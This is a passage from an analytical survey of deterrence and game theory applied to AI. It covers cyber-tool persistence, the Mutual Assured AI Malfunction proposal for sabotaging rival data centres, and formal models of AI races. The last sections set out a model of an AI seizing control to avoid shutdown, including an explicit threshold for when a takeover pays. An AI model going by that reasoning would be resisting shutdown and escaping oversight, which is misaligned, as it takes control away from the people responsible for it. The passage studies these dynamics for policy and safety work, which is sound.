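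Persistence can determine whether a tool's owner should use it now or wait for a crisis. In an invented example, the tool always stops working once its owner uses it. One month in ten is a crisis, and using the tool is worth 10 in a crisis and 1 in any other month. Using it at the first opportunity is therefore worth 1.9 on average. If persistence is 90 percent, keeping it for a crisis is worth 5.3, so the owner should wait. If persistence is 50 percent, keeping it is worth only 1.8, so the owner should use it without waiting.

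AI could lower the persistence of attack tools by helping defenders find and repair flaws. That would make the defenders' sites safer in the long run, but it would also give anyone holding an attack tool more reason to use it before it stopped working. Longer-lasting tools are also risky, because their owners save them for a crisis, when an attack is most likely to start a war.

These tools are also poor deterrents. A government can display a missile without losing the ability to use it, but an agent that proves it can break into a rival's sites may show the rival what to repair. If the agent hides this ability to protect it, the rival can't estimate its own C2 very well.

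### When neither side can be hurt

Two agents might each have so many safe backups that no attack can do lasting damage. If neither cares about harming the other, λ is 0 and every cost is 0, so each C1/C2 ratio is undefined (0/0). With λ at 0.3, all four costs would be 0.3 and the index would be 1, but only because the formula counts an unharmed rival as a loss.

The index is also misleading near this point. An agent that wanted only to keep at least one copy of itself might face a 0.1 percent chance of losing every copy if it struck first and a 1 percent chance if it went second. If its rival faced the same odds, the index would be 0.01, far worse than posture B's 0.31, even though neither agent has much to lose. Subtracting C1 from C2 gives 0.009, which is a much better guide to how little is at stake.

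### Sabotage between governments

Hendrycks and colleagues apply deterrence theory to governments that race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that one government's project would threaten a rival's survival whether that government kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and governments would hold back because they knew this. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

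The sabotage would start with spying and hidden interference, then move up to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, missile strikes on data centres. The proposal depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that building one underground can take three to five times as long, and they recommend that governments agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, data centres located far from cities, and a shared understanding of the order of escalation.

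In the usual Cold War reasoning, stability required vulnerable cities and weapons that were hard to destroy. MAIM treats data centres like cities. But if the AI systems inside them also carry out the cyberattacks, the data centres are weapons too, and the side that sabotages first may remove the other's means of responding. Vulnerable missile silos posed the same problem. The arrangement looks safer if each government can retaliate without relying on its data centres, as the United States and China can with their nuclear forces.

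Critics have mostly attacked the threat itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit enough of the other's sites without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

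Another difficulty is knowing when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with an earlier call for an international ban backed by airstrikes on rogue data centres. That ban depended on governments recognising a dangerous level of progress in time to stop it. Delaney points out that a nuclear strike is a single event, whereas an AI project can grow gradually without crossing an obvious line. But he adds that an unclear line can still deter, citing NATO, which has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before it is shot down.

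Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. He thinks it 70 percent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months, and if they did, 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are his own judgements, and he acknowledges that the second and third are linked, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

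*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal on the grounds that capable governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the situation stable. This is a stronger argument for inspections and clear communication than for leaving data centres exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. That is closer to Kent's preference for forces that can survive an attack.

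### Formal models of AI races

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the growing risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries.

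Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about disaster. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes nearly everything but a failure ruins both. Because a player suffers the same ruin whoever deploys, the severity of that ruin doesn't affect whether the player tries to go first. Tan finds that a worse potential disaster doesn't slow the race, and that it widens the range of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it.

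A simple example, much cruder than either model, suggests where the two differ. Suppose deployment has a 20 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 10, and an 80 percent chance of a prize worth 1 to whoever deploys. Deploying first is worth 0.8 − 2, or −1.2, while letting the rival deploy is worth −2. Deploying first is therefore better by 0.8, however bad the disaster is.

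But if neither deploys, both get 0. A player that isn't sure what its rival will do should therefore deploy only if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 1.2/2, or 60 percent. If the disaster would cost 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 96 percent. The size of the disaster stops mattering only when each player is certain that the other will deploy. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, since the model starts with the race already under way. Whether rivals in the real race will accelerate by default is an empirical question, and the answer largely determines whether fear of disaster can restrain anyone.

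The race might also provoke an attack before anybody wins. In the games in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and sends a signal about how it would behave. Its rival then chooses whether to attack while it still can. If the rival would lose 0.3 from a preventive war and 0.9 from being exploited later (invented figures), it should attack once it thinks exploitation is more than one-third likely. This is another strike threshold, but here the rival fears what will happen after the other side wins the race. A promise of restraint can help if breaking it would hurt the state that made it. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself this way, because the usual international pressures would no longer work on a country with such an advantage.

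Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, looks at pre-emption between an AI and the people who control it. The AI earns a reward r in each period until somebody shuts it down, which happens with probability h per period. It can also seize control at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. If γ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, it gains by seizing control when

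$$C < r\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}\right)$$

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r minus the cost, so the AI gains from a takeover that costs less than about 49 periods' reward. In Ellsberg's terms, the risk of shutdown is a cost of peace. People who understand the AI's position have a reason to shut it down first, and Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists in the model unless a takeover would leave the AI worse off. An AI whose goals made harming people extremely costly would meet that condition.

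The result depends heavily on the assumption that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI in this example would need a better than 51 percent chance of success before trying, even if the attempt had no other downside. Its controllers could therefore make a takeover unlikely to succeed instead of shutting the AI down first.
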